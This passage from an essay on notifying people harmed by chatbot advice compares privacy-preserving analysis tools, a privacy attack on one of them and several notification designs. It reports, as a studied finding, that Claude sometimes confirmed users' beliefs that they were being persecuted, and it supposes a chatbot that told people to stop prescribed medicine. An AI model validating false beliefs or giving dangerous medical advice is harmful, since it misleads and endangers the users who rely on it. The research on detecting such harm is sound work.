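3. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see only the descriptions and counts. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Suppose the company had run such a tool in March on 250,000 conversations and asked whether the chatbot had told anyone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If conversations followed the same proportions as users, about 5,000 would have concerned medicines and 500 would have contained the dangerous advice. The company could have found the fault within days instead of three years. But someone would have had to think of that question, because a group labelled "asks about blood pressure tablets" doesn't show whether the answers were right.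 Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is no use for finding rare events.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have already used the method to find a possible harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, they applied it to 1.5 million Claude conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a belief that others were persecuting them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for this and related harms became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so a company relying on complaints would probably miss the problem.

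For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could see that a user regretted sending a message Claude had written only if the user said so in the same chat. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that gave three outside research groups access to aggregate results. It states that each study draws a new sample and that the tool does not support following people over time, which means the tool can't show someone becoming dependent over a year.

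Researchers disagree about how well Clio protects privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on the researchers' own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats. An attacker who knew a few facts about a person and could add conversations to the data recovered that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling period only after a study ends. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and the team identified none. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial audit doesn't address this because it assumed an attacker who had only the published results. Annamalai and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded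 less often when they analysed more conversations at once.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead, called *differential privacy*. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every possible result *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) gives *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) gives *E*] + δ

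Here ε limits how much one conversation can change the odds of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Urania meets this condition by adding random noise to its counts and writing its summaries from common keywords, without looking at the conversations again. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that someone with several conversations can affect several results, so heavy users are harder to protect.

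The same formula shows why an analysis like this can't produce a list of people to warn. Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible, and the list is certain to include a woman because of one conversation about her medicines. The left-hand side is then 1, so the probability of listing her even if that conversation had never happened must be at least 1/e, or 37%, which would make the list useless. A larger ε would allow a more accurate list, but would give up the privacy the method is meant to provide.

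Clio has no such guarantee, and Anthropic can set it up to identify people. When the company uses Clio to catch users who break its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace the results to accounts. A company could use the same approach to find people its model had given bad advice, as long as it still had their conversations. If it found the fault within 30 days, it could add a hazard code to the affected exposure records and then delete the text as usual. It could then write to 4,000 people instead of two million. The code would reveal that those people had asked about their medicines, so it would need more protection than a version label.

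Google has extended aggregate analysis to AI that runs on people's own devices. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that processes the data inside sealed hardware, using software that outsiders can inspect. The newer system in its *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives Google only anonymous results about a whole population. A similar system could count the phones that had shown a hazard alert, which would fill one of the gaps in the Covid method.

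### Four hard cases

People who still have an account are easy to reach. The table compares the designs on four groups who are not.

| Design | Deleted account | No account | Open-weight model at home | Third party harmed by someone else's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin exposure record | Works if the company may keep the address | Fails | Fails | Works only if the deployer recorded that person |
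| Trustee | Works even if the company has closed, while the address is valid | Fails | Fails | Works only if the deployer recorded that person |
| Opt-in list | Works for those who joined | Works for those who joined | Works for those who joined and know which model they ran | Rarely works, since they had no reason to join |
| Device alert | Works if the history survives | Works if the app or browser kept a history | Works if the software supports it | Fails |
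| Public self-check | Works if they hear of it and remember the dates | Works if they hear of it and remember the dates | Works if they hear of it, since the file identifies the model | Works only if they know that AI was involved |
| Consenting sample | Reaches participants only | Reaches participants only | Reaches participants only | Works only if the study recruits such people |

A trustee is the best way to reach people who have deleted their accounts, and a device alert is the most promising way to reach people who never had an account. Both could be used at the same time, since the phone's history doesn't depend on the trustee's list.

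Most of these methods are untried for chatbots. Implant registers, device tracking, product registration, Covid alerts and Facebook's self-check have operated at scale, but for other purposes. Anthropic uses Clio on real conversations, and Google has announced working systems for on-device AI, but these systems produce statistics rather than warnings. Urania is a research proposal. The chatbot versions of the thin record, the trustee and the device alert described here are extrapolations from medicine and the pandemic.

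Third parties are the hardest to reach with any of these methods. An employer has its job applicants' details, but if a woman asked the March version about her father's heart tablets and passed on the answer, no company has a record of him. In Covid tracing, human tracers asked infected people whom they had met, and could reach relatives and classmates who didn't have the app. A company notifying users about the March version could likewise ask them to tell anyone they had advised. That might reach the woman's father, but it would not help a patient whose doctor had got out of practice and missed an adenoma, because neither the patient nor the doctor would know that AI had played a part.
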